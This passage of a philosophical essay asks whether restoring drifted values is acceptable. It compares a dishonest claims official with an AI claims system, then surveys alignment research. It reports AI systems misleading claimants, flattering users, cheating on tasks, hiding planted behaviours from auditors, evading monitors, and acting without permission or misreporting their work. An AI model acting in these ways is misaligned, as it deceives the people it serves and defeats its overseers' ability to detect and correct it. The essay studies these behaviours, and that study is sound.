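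Two criminologists at the University of Melbourne, Norval Morris and Donald Buckle, answered Lewis at the time. They argued that the courts could keep control of the experts, who should be "on tap and yet not on top". They also accused him of forgetting the criminal's future victims, and pointed out that nobody objects to restricting people who have an infectious disease. In the official's case, a court could require proof that she had misled claimants before doctors treated her. That would protect her from a superior who called it drift when she paid claimants too generously, but it would not answer Lewis's complaint that she was being handled like a child.

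Shaw's *Justice without Moral Responsibility?* (2019) challenges Lewis's claim that justice depends on desert. Shaw imagines Timothy, a gentle man with severe learning disabilities who is not morally responsible for what he does. Someone with similar disabilities has committed a horrible act of violence, and a riot will follow unless the authorities catch the attacker. They cannot find him, so they frame Timothy and lock him up in a secure hospital. Nobody says that Timothy deserves this, but the authorities have clearly treated him unjustly, because they have told a terrible lie about him and used him merely as a means of keeping the peace. Shaw concludes that people have claims of justice because they are persons, whether or not they are morally responsible.

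Her argument seems decisive against Lewis's more sweeping claim. If the fund restored an honest official just to reassure the public, the official could complain of injustice without mentioning desert. Her argument also suggests that Lewis was too quick to treat comparison with a child as a loss of rights, since children have rights too. But the dishonest official, unlike Timothy, knew that the fund paid for carpets and said that it didn't. If her employers send her to the doctors without asking her to explain herself, they may respect all the rights she shares with Timothy and still fail to treat her as someone who can answer for what she did. They could avoid this by blaming her as well as restoring her.

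### Herbert Morris and the right to punishment

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), the philosopher Herbert Morris argues that wrongdoers have a right to punishment. According to *The right to punishment*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, he derives this right from a right to be treated as a person, which he considers inalienable and absolute. He argues that a system of punishment respects criminals' rights more than a system of therapy does. In his view, to treat someone as a person, we must let her choices determine what happens to her and respond to her in a way that respects those choices. Therapy treats a crime as a symptom, as though the criminal had not chosen it.

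This explains what is wrong with restoring the official's earlier values against her will. She can choose to lie, and her choice affects the claimant, but it never determines what she will be like next year. Fining or dismissing her would at least treat the lie as her decision and let her draw her own conclusions.

Holmen argues against similar views, which hold that a punishment is disrespectful if it damages an offender's capacity for rational choice. Suppose you are deciding which of three desires to act on, and a brain implant alters one of them. Holmen thinks you are still as capable of choosing among them as before. Some interventions might even improve that capacity, for example by weakening an irresistible urge. Restoration could pass this test, since the official may reason just as well on Tuesday as she did the week before.

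This is only a partial answer to Herbert Morris, because he asks us to respect people's choices as well as their capacity to choose. If a clerk secretly changes your vote after you have cast it, you can still vote, but he has not respected your choice. Consent would be a better answer. If the official agreed to restoration when she took the post, the doctors are carrying out one of her own choices, though they may be overriding a later one.

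Another account of respect, from the philosopher Christopher Bennett, counts against detecting moral drift as well as treating it. Bennett argues that once a court knows that an offender has the basic capacities of a moral agent, it should treat her as opaque, responding to what she did without asking what in her character made her do it. On this view the auditors may read the official's letters, but the doctors may not examine her values to see how far they have moved. Holmen objects that a court bound by this rule could not spare a traumatised man a prison sentence that would make him ill, because doing so would mean acting on facts about his mind. Bennett also allows exceptions where the consequences would otherwise be too awful, though lies about carpets would hardly be serious enough.

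According to other notes from Pomona College, Herbert Morris also developed a paternalistic theory in which punishment improves the wrongdoer, modelled on how punishment works in a child's development. So he did not object to making wrongdoers better. A parent who sends a boy to his room for hitting his sister hopes he will come to see why it was wrong. If she could reset him to the day before, she would have a peaceful house, but he would not have learned why he shouldn't hit his sister.

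### The perseverance of the saints

Some Protestants have long believed in something like guaranteed restoration. Chapter 17 of the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of doctrine from the 1640s (given legal force in Scotland by the *Confession of Faith Ratification Act 1690*), deals with the "perseverance of the saints". The saints are everyone God has chosen to save, and under this doctrine they can never fall away from grace totally or finally. Like the official, they can still fall for a time. They may "fall into grievous sins", harden their own hearts and hurt other people.

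Persson and Savulescu contrast the God Machine with a God who could block atrocious decisions but never does. The God of the Westminster Confession also lets the saved sin gravely, but makes sure they return to him.

An obvious objection is that there is no merit in persevering if one is bound to succeed. Believers in the doctrine can agree. According to the *Confession of Faith Ratification Act 1690*, perseverance depends on God's unchangeable decision to save them and on the merit of Christ, among other things, and not on their own free will, so they were never meant to take credit for it. The objection is a bigger problem for someone who wants both to guarantee the official's honesty and to praise her for it.

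The doctrine differs from the official's treatment in how the return happens. The Baptist version of the chapter, in Blue Letter Bible's *Baptist Confession of 1689*, describes God as continuing to produce faith and repentance in the people he has chosen. So the sinner comes back by repenting, even though God causes the repentance. A compatibilist could say the repentance is still the sinner's own.

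King David is a traditional example. He slept with Bathsheba and arranged for her husband Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan then told him about a rich man who had taken a poor man's only lamb. David was furious and said that the rich man deserved to die, and Nathan answered that David was the man. David had condemned himself before he knew whom he was judging. An auditor could try the same with the official by showing her the June letter without her name and asking what the writer owes the man with the flooded kitchen. She might see the point at once, or she might say that the writer owes him nothing. Calvinists believe that God can make repentance certain, but an auditor cannot, so the fund keeps its doctors.

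## Whether an AI is an agent that can fall

The official is a moral agent before and after her treatment, so it makes sense to ask how much freedom the doctors have taken from her. The insurer's claims system may never have had that freedom. If it is only a complicated version of the faulty calculator, then loading a saved copy is a repair, and Harris's objection doesn't apply. The objection applies only to a system that can make choices and recognise moral reasons when it makes them.

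Engineers can rerun the system's decision from the same starting point, which nobody can do with the official. Suppose they have a copy of the system, including its notes, from just before it first gave a claimant a false answer about her carpet. They ask it the claimant's question 1,000 times, reloading the copy before each run. It answers truthfully 970 times and misleadingly 30 times. Was it free to mislead her?

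The answers vary because of how a language model writes. It builds a text out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one, usually with the help of a random number. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens already chosen:

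P(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

The sum of these products over all the misleading answers is the probability that the copy misleads this claimant. If that probability is 3%, most sets of 1,000 runs will contain between 20 and 40 misleading answers.

Engineers can also remove the variation by making the software always pick the most probable token, in which case all 1,000 answers should be the same. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed, so engineers who record the seed can normally reproduce any of the 30 false answers word for word.

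### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an AI system could have free will. On his account, anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take different courses of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

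List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need them to explain its behaviour. A chess computer does not qualify, because we can describe it equally well as a rule that leads from each board position to the next. A system that reads policies and adapts its letters to claimants is much harder to explain without mentioning what it takes a policy to cover and what it is trying to achieve. List treats the success of such an explanation as evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

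These explanations already assume alternatives. An economist who explains why a customer bought tea supposes that she could have bought coffee. List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system, so a computer can have alternatives even though its exact state and program settle what it does next. Only one answer can follow from the exact state of the insurer's computer, including the seed, but either answer is possible if we specify only what the system believes about the policy and what it wants. Over the 1,000 runs, it gave both.

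However, List does not require the answers to vary. He never orders alcohol in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he still chooses his drink. A copy that told the truth 1,000 times might also have had a choice each time.

Causal control is harder to establish. On List's account, an intention to vote "yes" controls whether an arm goes up if the arm would stay down without the intention and would go up with it in similar circumstances. The claims system began every run with the same beliefs and goals, and it told the truth in 97% of runs, so those beliefs and goals cannot be what made the other 3% different.

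Something that happened during the 30 runs might have caused the false answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose that in those 30 runs and no others, the system first wrote that the claimant would settle sooner if she thought the policy excluded carpets. It would then have had a plan that controlled its answer. Chance would have led it to the plan, but List does not require agents to control everything that shapes their choices. If instead the reasoning was the same in all 1,000 runs and a stray "not" got into 30 of the answers, misleading the claimant was no more an action than a slip of the tongue. The engineers therefore cannot tell from the totals alone whether the system met List's conditions.

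### Keshet on sampling and authorship

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the system chose neither the 30 false answers nor the 970 true ones. Picking tokens at random makes the output less predictable but does not make the system its author. Turning the randomness off would not make it the author either, since Keshet does not think freedom depends on indeterminism.

Keshet thinks moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. The agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the weather only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model may write in one conversation that people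 ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

Keshet is right about sampling, and List would have no reason to disagree, since he doesn't equate freedom with unpredictability. They disagree about whether the system has beliefs and goals of its own. Keshet argues that it does not, partly because training teaches a model only to predict the next token in human text. This argument leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model produce its own answers and adjust it towards those that score well. A system trained this way may still lack beliefs, but its training has rewarded it for more than imitating text.

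Keshet also relies on the fact that statistical patterns govern everything the model writes. List answers this kind of argument with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person consists of trillions of mindless cells, so a mindless mechanism at one level does not rule out an agent at another. Keshet would say that treating the system as if it had beliefs may be useful even if it doesn't really have any. But he allows that genuine meaning may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain what a brain has that this mechanism lacks.

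His point about promises is stronger because engineers can test it. They could show the system all 1,000 answers and ask which it stands by. If it defended whichever answer it had given last, Keshet would seem to be right that it commits itself to nothing. If it consistently disowned the 30 false answers and then corrected the payments, the case would be less clear. Keshet could say that disowning an answer is only more text, but then it is hard to see what a system could do that would count as evidence against him.

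### Van Inwagen's replays

In 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined the engineers' experiment for a human being. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and the state of the world and the laws of nature don't settle what she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to the moment before her decision a thousand times, letting events run again each time. In van Inwagen's figures, which *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* reproduces, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. He thinks anyone watching would become convinced that her next answer was a matter of chance. The argument is a problem for libertarians about free will, who hold that people have free will and that a free choice must be undetermined.

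Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets the argument out in steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then as the replays continue, the ratio of lies to truths will almost certainly settle at some definite number.
2. If the ratio would settle in this way, each answer had a definite probability before she chose.
3. An act that has a definite probability beforehand is not free.
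4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

Most critics have attacked step 3, but Buchak attacks step 1. The ratio of heads to tails settles when we keep tossing a coin because the coin has the same probability of landing heads each time. Van Inwagen assumes that Alice is like the coin in this respect, which is what he is trying to prove. She might instead lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. Lies would then make up 10% of the first 10 replays, 91% of the first 100 and about 9% of the first 1,000, and the proportion would never settle.

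A settled ratio may not count against Alice's control anyway. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, compares it with the other patterns observers might see, and argues that it is neutral or even evidence for her control. If she lied in every replay, we might suspect that something was making her lie. If the ratio swung back and forth forever, as in Buchak's example, she would hardly seem to have more control over what she said.

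Buchak's reply doesn't work for the claims system, because the system really is like the coin. The model calculates the probabilities from which the software draws, so the engineers don't have to infer a fixed probability from the 1,000 runs. Anyone who accepts step 3 therefore has to say that the system was not free in any run, including the 970 in which it told the truth. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would call free. The claims system's answers are openly randomised outcomes, so there is no such distinction to draw in its case.

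The engineers' runs also differ from Alice's replays in that God restores everything, whereas the engineers restore everything except the seed. If they restored the seed as well, the system would give the same answer every time, and this would become the libertarian's reason for denying that it was free. Using random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, would make its answers truly undetermined, but only in the way that tossing a coin would.

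### What a compatibilist would look for

Compatibilists have less reason to care about the split between 970 and 30. The system could have guidance control even if it could not have given the other answer, as in a Frankfurt case, provided that its way of deciding responds to reasons.

The engineers can investigate this by changing the reasons and repeating the runs. Suppose the number of false answers falls from 30 to none when they remove the reward for closing files quickly, and rises to 200 when they double it. The system is then responding to a reason, though a bad one. Suppose they also add a line in which the claimant says that her baby is crawling on bare concrete. If the false answers become rarer, the system also seems to be responding to a moral reason, as Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. If the number stays near 30 whatever the engineers change, the false answers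 look more like a fault than a series of decisions.

Keshet accepts that responding to reasons is what matters, but says these models don't do so because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. That doesn't follow, because a statistical process might be how a system responds to reasons. Keshet could object that a model might react to the word "baby" without recognising that the claimant's situation is a reason to be honest. The engineers could try to rule this out by describing similar hardships in very different words, and by mentioning babies who have nothing to do with the carpet.

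Even a system that passed these tests might not be deciding in a way that was its own. The compatibilists who excuse Kurt because someone brainwashed him will ask how the claims system acquired its way of deciding, and it got that from its developers.

### Free will without moral agency

List holds that moral responsibility requires moral agency as well as free will, so an AI system could have free will without being morally responsible. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, but we don't blame a chimpanzee for stealing fruit. The claims system could therefore have been free to give a false answer without being able to recognize anything wrong with it, which is less than Harris means by the freedom to fall.

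Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, further distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also answer for what they do. A small boy who hits his sister may be only a deontic moral agent, if he has done something wrong but is too young to deserve blame. This matters for Harris's objection because an AI that was only a deontic moral agent could fall, but it would deserve neither blame for falling nor credit for not falling.

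Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be moral agents of both kinds without being conscious, but that the systems that existed in January 2025 were not. Semler argues that they had no mental states, whether we judge by how well attributing beliefs to them explains their behaviour or by looking for representations inside them, and so could not act intentionally. They also lacked moral understanding and did not respond to moral reasons. Semler concludes that handing a moral decision to such a system is wrong even if its answers are accurate, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. On this view, the insurer gave up moral action when it stopped employing people to write honest letters, even before the system drifted.

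AI systems have since improved a great deal, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar verdict on more recent ones in *Artificial Persons*. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair principles. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could have both without being able to feel anything. They do not think current systems have either, although these systems can already explain the main moral theories and pick out what matters morally in an unfamiliar case.

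Lack of persistence is one obstacle. People exercise the two powers over a whole life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a running copy of a model that lasts only a few minutes could be a person. Each of the engineers' 1,000 runs ends after one answer. The insurer's working system is a better candidate for personhood because it keeps its notes for months, and it is the system that drifts.

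Another requirement is that the agent act from a principle rather than merely comply with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take this to mean a commitment that holds even when breaking the principle would benefit the agent. They point out that researchers can test an AI for such a commitment by repeating a situation with different incentives, which is impossible with a person. However, a capable system may notice the test and behave better than usual.

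They also suggest that software which intercepts forbidden actions could help supply the commitment. This seems too generous, because the God Machine makes Ben reliably spare his uncle, yet Ben isn't acting on a principle. They could reply that the intercepting software is part of the AI, as a conscience is part of a person. But a conscience gives a person a reason to stop, and this software could stop the AI without giving it one.

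### Ends that came from training

Suppose a future version of the claims system did value honesty. One might doubt that the value was really its own, because its developers would have trained it to have that value. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection applies equally to human beings. Upbringing and culture limit which ways of life a child will later find attractive or even intelligible, but we don't conclude that adults have no values of their own. People can revise the values they grew up with, though often with great effort, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why an AI should be less able to do so. They think requiring a completely free choice of values would be too demanding for either.

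This is a good answer to the claim that trained values can never belong to an agent. It is less reassuring when developers aim at one particular result, such as a system that serves willingly and never wants to do anything else. Parents usually hope their children will share their values, but unlike developers, they cannot test thousands of versions and keep the most obedient one.

The answer also creates a difficulty for guaranteed restoration. If a trained value becomes the system's own because the system can revise it, then reversing its revisions weakens its claim to the value. How much depends on which revisions the engineers reverse. Suppose the system concludes, after handling many claims, that it should mention carpets even to claimants who have not asked about them. If the engineers keep that change and undo only changes for the worse, the system can still revise its values for the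 better. If they restore the first week's copy every time, it keeps no revision for long, and its honesty is its own only in the way a child's first opinions are the child's.

### Building agents that cannot fall

Some philosophers think nobody should give an AI the freedom to fall. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects eight contributors' separate views on machines that make moral decisions. One of them, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas, expects that an AI that can reason about any subject and move freely among people will need to make moral decisions for itself. But he thinks its moral freedom should never be absolute. People sometimes abandon moral thinking altogether because it suits them, and Rosas would not allow an AI to do that.

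Rosas's agent would still have some freedom. Rosas says that a simple care robot, which follows rules its programmers derived from moral principles, has no moral freedom. A more advanced agent would reason from the principles themselves. It might reach a conclusion that others called unethical, for example in a dilemma where any decision violates someone's rights, but it would never set morality aside for its own benefit.

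Rosas thinks developers can achieve this because whether an agent puts self-interest above a moral norm depends on how they program it. But the claims system could mislead claimants even if its developers had followed Rosas's advice. It learned to do so from its notes, not from its programmers, and it may have no self-interest, since the insurer gains when a claimant forgets to claim for her carpet. It also wasn't facing a dilemma or mistaken about the policy.

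If the first four steps of Harris's objection are sound, Rosas's agent is neither autonomous nor virtuous, no matter how well it reasons about dilemmas. Rosas could accept this, since he wants artificial agents that help people and avoid harming them, and an agent can do both without being virtuous.

Harris's later emphasis on deciding for reasons narrows his objection. If the 30 false answers came only from a random number, the system was not exercising the freedom to fall when it gave them. The engineers could make the software always pick the most probable token, and even if the system then told the truth 1,000 times out of 1,000, they would not have removed anything Harris values. It would be different if the system had misled the claimant because it weighed her interests against the insurer's and decided that hers mattered less.

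Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the 2019 discussion, would rather not build a system that could decide in that way. They say that ethical machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and they see this as an advantage. They don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and if a machine does behave badly, they want to blame the people who designed and built it. By the same reasoning, those people would presumably also deserve the credit for the 970 honest answers.

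## How AI systems are kept at, or returned to, intended values

Besides loading a saved copy, the insurer's engineers can try to train the system so that it never learns to mislead, adjust its internal activity while it writes, check its letters before they go out, or retrain it once it has gone wrong. Most of the evidence on these other methods comes from experiments in which researchers first made a language model worse on purpose.

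Training a model on wrong answers in one field can make it behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from a single field, such as car maintenance, each with a wrong answer. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The paper suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, including unpleasant ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the sort of character who would give it. If so, an insurer that trained its system on letters that dishonestly left out carpets might find that the system had become dishonest about much else.

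### Preventing a bad trait from forming

Engineers can't always keep bad examples out of training. Some of an insurer's old letters may be misleading, and a system that learns by trial and error may come up with misleading letters of its own. Inoculation prompting makes such examples less harmful. Before each bad example, engineers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "leave out anything the claimant has not mentioned". They remove the instruction when training is over. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows it much less without the instruction.

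*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this on models that learned by trial and error to cheat on their tasks. Models that learned to cheat without any special instruction also became worse in other ways, but models whose instructions presented cheating as acceptable did about as well on the same tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The paper also tried to produce this protection by training a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model professed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not keep it from becoming worse in other ways when it learned to cheat. Its professed belief evidently had little influence on what it learned from cheating.

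Preventative steering works on the model's internal activity instead. At each step of its calculation, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations over answers that show a trait and over answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

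A persona vector is roughly the direction in which a model's activations move when the model shows a trait, such as malice. To keep a model from becoming malicious, engineers add a multiple of this vector to the activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. Training on malicious answers normally changes the model so that its activations move in that direction. If the engineers have already moved them there, training changes the model less, and may even push it the other way.

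In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this reversal, though they think it is only part of the explanation. They trained a small open model on extremely malicious answers, and a second model scored its new answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.7 after ordinary training, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. With milder training data, the averages were 34.3, 1.3 and 2.0, respectively.

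Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the malice, but also harmless lessons. Grant and colleagues tested this by writing all the malicious answers in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. After ordinary training, 99% of the model's text was in capitals, and even the moderate settings reduced this to a little over half. A well-protected claims system might likewise fail to learn what plumbers now charge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) adds that earlier work on the method had not checked whether it makes models less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

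Both methods act before the choice and leave the finished system free to write whatever it chooses, so they are closest to improving motives. But they only preserve motives, which is more like keeping a child out of bad company than giving the official a drug for sympathy. Inoculation may not even remove the trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* proposes using a single invented word as the instruction and deleting that word before anyone uses the model, so that no user can type it. The model may then keep a capacity for bad behaviour but lose the cue that would trigger it, like a man who could walk out of Locke's room if someone unlocked the door.

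### Adjusting the model while it runs

A model can also drift within a single conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The activations differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the models' usual helpful assistant, so the researchers could measure how far a model had moved from it. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about whether they were conscious, and one model ended up encouraging a simulated user's thoughts of suicide.

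This kind of drift can reverse without an engineer intervening. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. In one conversation, a model that had been playing a criminal information broker returned to its usual range after several ordinary practical questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

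To prevent drift, they use activation capping. They choose a minimum value, τ, for the model's position and apply this rule as it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activations, v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along v. Suppose τ is 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so h doesn't change. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the rule adds 3v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 10.

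Lu and colleagues tested capping on two of the models with 1,100 prompts designed to draw them into harmful roles. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. A capped model can still play a part and choose its own words. When it played the information broker, it refused or suggested legal alternatives.

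Capping resembles the God Machine in that it acts only below a threshold, but it doesn't wait for a bad decision. It changes the state from which all the model's decisions come, which is more like improving motives. Engineers have to keep applying it because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the assistant's average position, so the rule probably makes frequent small corrections even in harmless conversations, like an instructor who keeps nudging Sally's car.

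Steering a running model is less effective once training has corrupted it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model that gave no misaligned answers until researchers trained it on risky financial advice, after which 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. Pushing its activations towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the technique. The steered model also did better on a separate honesty test than it had before the bad training, so the remaining misaligned answers may reflect the loss of values other than honesty. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) warns against thinking of traits as sliders, since some resist steering and some interfere with one another.

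### Stopping an output

A filter is a separate program that reads a system's output and holds back whatever it classifies as harmful. It changes nothing inside the system. The claims system could still decide to mislead a claimant and write the letter, but the claimant would never receive it. A filter is therefore a pure case of blocking, like a God Machine that acts just after the decision.

A filter can stop only what it recognises. For example, a letter that mentions the ceiling but not the carpet looks normal to a filter that hasn't also read the insurance claim and the policy. Developers can give a monitoring program more information by letting it read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, says that the company monitors all use outside the company in which the model operates tools. It presents good training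 as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop is probably mostly real, since the company's other tests also found Astra better behaved. But it is weaker evidence of good conduct because Astra's written reasoning, which the monitor reads, is less likely to reveal misconduct. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

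### Retraining after drift

Engineers can retrain a drifted model on good examples. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o worse by training it on 6,000 pieces of insecure computer code, then retrained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced malicious answers on their main test to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The advice seems to have suppressed the wider effects of the bad training without undoing the tendency to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their level before the bad training, even after longer retraining.

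When a misaligned model is retrained, the content of the training texts may matter less than which model it learns to imitate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment in which a misaligned model learned to match the probabilities that a well-behaved model gave to each possible next token. The training texts were 800 of the harmful examples that had made the model misaligned, yet its misalignment fell almost to zero.

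Some of these rapid cures may be less impressive than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put a model through a cycle like the insurer's, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the cure looked much slower, and the second round of risky advice corrupted the model again. They studied one model and mainly one kind of advice, but their results give the insurer no reason to expect a restored system to be harder to corrupt the next time.

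Preventative steering can also treat a trait a model already has. Grant and colleagues continued training an already malicious model on malicious answers. Its score for evil ended up 61 points lower with steering than without it. Inoculation, with an instruction drawn at random from a set of three, made a difference of less than one point.

Retraining reverts a model's values after they have drifted. It moves the model to a new state that resembles the old one rather than restoring the old one exactly, and the model may keep harmless things it has learned in the meantime. Afterwards the model makes its own decisions again, and nothing stops it from making a bad one. Of all the methods, retraining looks most like re-education, but the training examples change the model's weights whether or not the model would accept them as reasons to change.

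### Rollback

Rollback requires only a saved copy of the earlier model. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to undo an update to GPT-4o, a very widely used model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

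This drift came from the developer's training, not from stored notes, but the mechanism is similar, since users reward agreement much as the insurer rewards closed files. After the rollback, the earlier version could answer as it had before, and nothing blocked its decisions. Rollback is therefore the clearest way to revert values, and the only one of these methods that restores the model's exact earlier weights.

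Restoring an earlier version of a system doesn't remove whatever made it drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) deals with agents that drift because of something they read during a task. If an agent won't encounter that material again, engineers need only restore its earlier record of the conversation. If it will, for instance because the material is in a mailbox it rereads, the restored agent also needs a warning to ignore it. The insurer has left its reward for closing files in place, so its restored system goes wrong again. A warning about that reward would be the only remedy in this section that gives the system a reason to behave differently. It would do for the system roughly what rereading the June letter might do for the official.

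### How much drift goes unnoticed

Restoration can be guaranteed only if someone detects every drift. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI misjudged the evidence it had before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the update.

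Even a conspicuous change can take months to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality only after it had released GPT-5.4. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses and two thirds of the mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread to responses without it. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too, so the company added an instruction to restrain it. Nobody hurried, partly because the habit was harmless. A claims system that became slightly less forthcoming with each version might attract even less attention, because missing information is harder to notice than an odd word.

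Developers sometimes catch a regression before release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026) explains in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. Because the public never received this version, no public rollback was needed.

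We can't estimate from these cases how often drift goes unnoticed, because they include only drift that someone found. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

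Repeating the same audit may miss the same faults again, because some faults are much harder to find than others. By chatting alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The chance of missing a fault five times in a row may therefore be higher than the roughly 1% (0.42⁵ ≈ 0.013) expected if every investigation had an independent 58% chance of success. A good auditor today might do considerably better with the insurer's system, because the investigator was a small model by current standards and a model that drifts in the ordinary way has not been specially trained to deny it.

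Looking inside a model can reveal problems before behavioural tests do. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that corresponded to a "toxic persona". It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test. Misbehaviour appeared in those tests only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which an auditor often won't know.

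### Whether the repair is complete

A retrained model can pass its tests without having fully recovered. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave them about ten times as often (0.41%) when the questions were formatted like the insecure-code training. A model never trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers.

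This is a low rate, but at 200 claims a day, 0.41% would come to about four misled claimants in a working week. The experiment used artificial questions, so the figure is only an illustration. More generally, a model can learn to behave badly in some circumstances and well in others, and an auditor who tests only the latter will think the repair has worked. Dubiński and colleagues found similar remnants of bad behaviour after inoculation prompting and after mixing bad examples with good ones. They still think these methods may be worth using, because the methods reduce misbehaviour in both kinds of circumstances.

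Rollback leaves no such remnant if the saved copy is older than the bad training and includes the notes. But the engineers have to notice the drift and know when it began. If the system had already been leaving out carpets for a month when they saved the copy, restoring it would bring back a milder version of the same fault.

### The objection without the guarantee

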